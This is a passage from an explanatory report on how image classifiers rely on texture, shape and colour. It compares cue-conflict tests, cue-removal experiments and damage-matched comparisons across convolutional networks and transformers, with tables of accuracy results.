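Long before such agents existed, researchers disagreed about whether image classifiers mainly use texture or shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which the two conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks, and counted how often each answer matched the shape or the texture:

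shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%, so all of them classified images by texture more often than by shape.

This preference comes largely from training. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar effect with more natural changes to the training photographs, distorting their colours, adding blur and noise, and cropping them less severely. Together with longer training, these changes raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its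 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that the later layers of ordinary networks contain more information about shape than the networks use to make their predictions.

The shape-bias score ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of pictures and the texture for 48.4%, so it chose neither for about 40%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The usual test also allows only a few categories as answers. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they got the shape right 4% of the time and the texture 21%. People also had trouble with the pictures and often disagreed about which texture they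 saw.

Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. They ranked the classes by score and gave the network 1 point if the correct class came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. By this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But the shapes and textures come from different classes, ten that people recognise easily by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. The share depends on how easy each set is, so 0.49 doesn't mean ResNet-50 relies equally on both cues in ordinary photographs.

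### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises other objections to the conflict test. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more texture than shape. The texture images also include colours and pieces of outline. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them think of shape.

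Their own test weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 broad categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

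| Viewer | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
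| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but the image changes they compare differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter leaves 52% of the texture. Accuracy might fall further after shuffling simply because shuffling does more damage. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could lower accuracy however much a network relies on shape.

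### Why the two designs can disagree

A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a cat's shape adds 2 to the "cat" score and 1 to the "dog" score. Fur adds 3 each to "cat", "dog" and "bear", and elephant skin adds 3 to "elephant".

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Bear | Elephant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
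| Cat shape with elephant skin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat with texture removed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Three-way tie |

When an image combines a cat's shape with elephant skin, the network predicts "elephant" because the skin raises the elephant score more than the shape raises the cat score. But this network can recognise a cat without its fur, and can't recognise one without its shape because many animals have fur. The conflict test shows which cue is stronger when the two indicate different classes. Removing each cue separately shows which one the network needs, which is closer to what this report calls reliance, provided that the removals are comparable.

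### Comparing changes that do equal damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to make the removals comparable by measuring how much harder each one makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe every image with a fixed set of simple features, without using the networks under test, and calculate

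J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories).

The damage from a change is then

damage = 1 − J_changed / J_original.

For example, if blurring lowers J from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. A fair comparison would use a shape distortion that also has a damage of 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite.

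Jiang and colleagues also changed the images in different ways, so matching the damage may not explain the reversal. They replaced shuffling with smooth warping, and their main texture test used Gaussian blur, which softens edges more than the earlier filter did. In a preliminary test without matching, which used a single strength of each change, four of the five networks already did worse with blurring. Blurring also lowered one of the study's two shape measures to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy could come from lost outlines.

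Another weakness is that the damage measure is fitted to only 800 images, each described by up to 512 numbers, and J_original is calculated from the same images. With so many numbers per image, part of the original separation between categories is probably due to chance, and almost any change to the images would disrupt that part. Two changes with the same damage score may therefore remove different amounts of useful information.

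The removal tests leave open whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or on shape, and the answer may depend on which part of a shape or texture the researcher removes. Their results for colour are more consistent. The five convolutional networks in Jiang and colleagues' study lost about 9% of their accuracy on average when the photographs were converted to greyscale, much less than when the photographs were blurred or warped.

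### Colour matters more for some tasks

Colour has a small effect on predictions for broad categories such as "car" and "bird". Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on several image collections in their normal colours. They then tested it on greyscale photographs and on photographs with the colour channels swapped, so that a red strawberry looks blue.

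| Task | Normal colours | Greyscale | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 general categories | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| 37 breeds of cat and dog | 69% | 48% | 32% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 92% | 17% | 10% |
| 200 bird species | 61% | 12% | 6% |

The network that distinguishes bird species loses four fifths of its accuracy without colour. Many species have similar shapes, so colour is among the best ways to tell them apart. Wrong colours reduce accuracy more than missing colours in every row, probably because they can point to another species or flower. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with other convolutional architectures.

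Training can reduce this reliance on colour. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on greyscale birds from 12% to 31%. When Singh and colleagues also included swapped colours in an earlier stage of training, the network scored 70% on birds with swapped colours and 45% on greyscale ones. It may have learned to use the contrast between a bird's colours, whatever they are, which greyscale mostly removes. Familiarity with swapped colours could also explain part of the difference.

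Another way to compare cues is to train a separate network on each one. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained one network on depth maps that show only an object's shape, one on small greyscale patches of its surface, and one on scrambled images that keep only its colours. A fourth network combined the three. On classes chosen because they seemed to differ mainly in shape, the shape network got 90% right and the colour network 71%. The colour network did better on classes chosen for colour, with 82% against 70% for the shape network. For the bird photographs, colour contributed most to the combined prediction.

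These results show how much each cue can contribute when a network has to use it. An ordinary classifier receives all three cues at once and may not use one that would have helped, so the method describes the task better than it describes any existing classifier.

The attributes a classifier relies on also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues repeated their removal tests with ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks generally depended most on colour, as one might expect for images of stained tissue and skin. The networks for aerial and satellite photographs were the most sensitive to smoothing, probably because fields and housing look like repeating patterns from above. A finding about ImageNet classifiers therefore may not apply to a network trained on tissue slides, even one with the same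 architecture.

### Newer architectures and training methods

Transformers usually lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when researchers weaken a cue. In Jiang and colleagues' preliminary test, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy after blurring, compared with 68% for the five convolutional networks. After warping, the figures were 84% and 72%. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that Swin, a transformer that first combines information within small windows, recognises pure shapes better than the plain ViT. Swin also kept more accuracy than ViT when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the 6 × 6 pieces.

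But the models also differ in training, which can matter more than architecture. Modern training raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% on the 6 × 6 shuffle, close to ViT's 64%. That left it only 14 percentage points behind CLIP, the best transformer in that test, and training may explain some of this gap too, because CLIP learned from captioned images. EfficientNet, a convolutional network with fairly modern training, still kept only 24%, so better training doesn't help every design equally.

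Some of the improvement may come from training on similar images. Modern training often hides parts of a photograph, which resembles the damage from shuffling, and Burgert and colleagues warn that this could affect their results. A network trained this way may score well on shuffled photographs without relying any less on local shape in intact ones.
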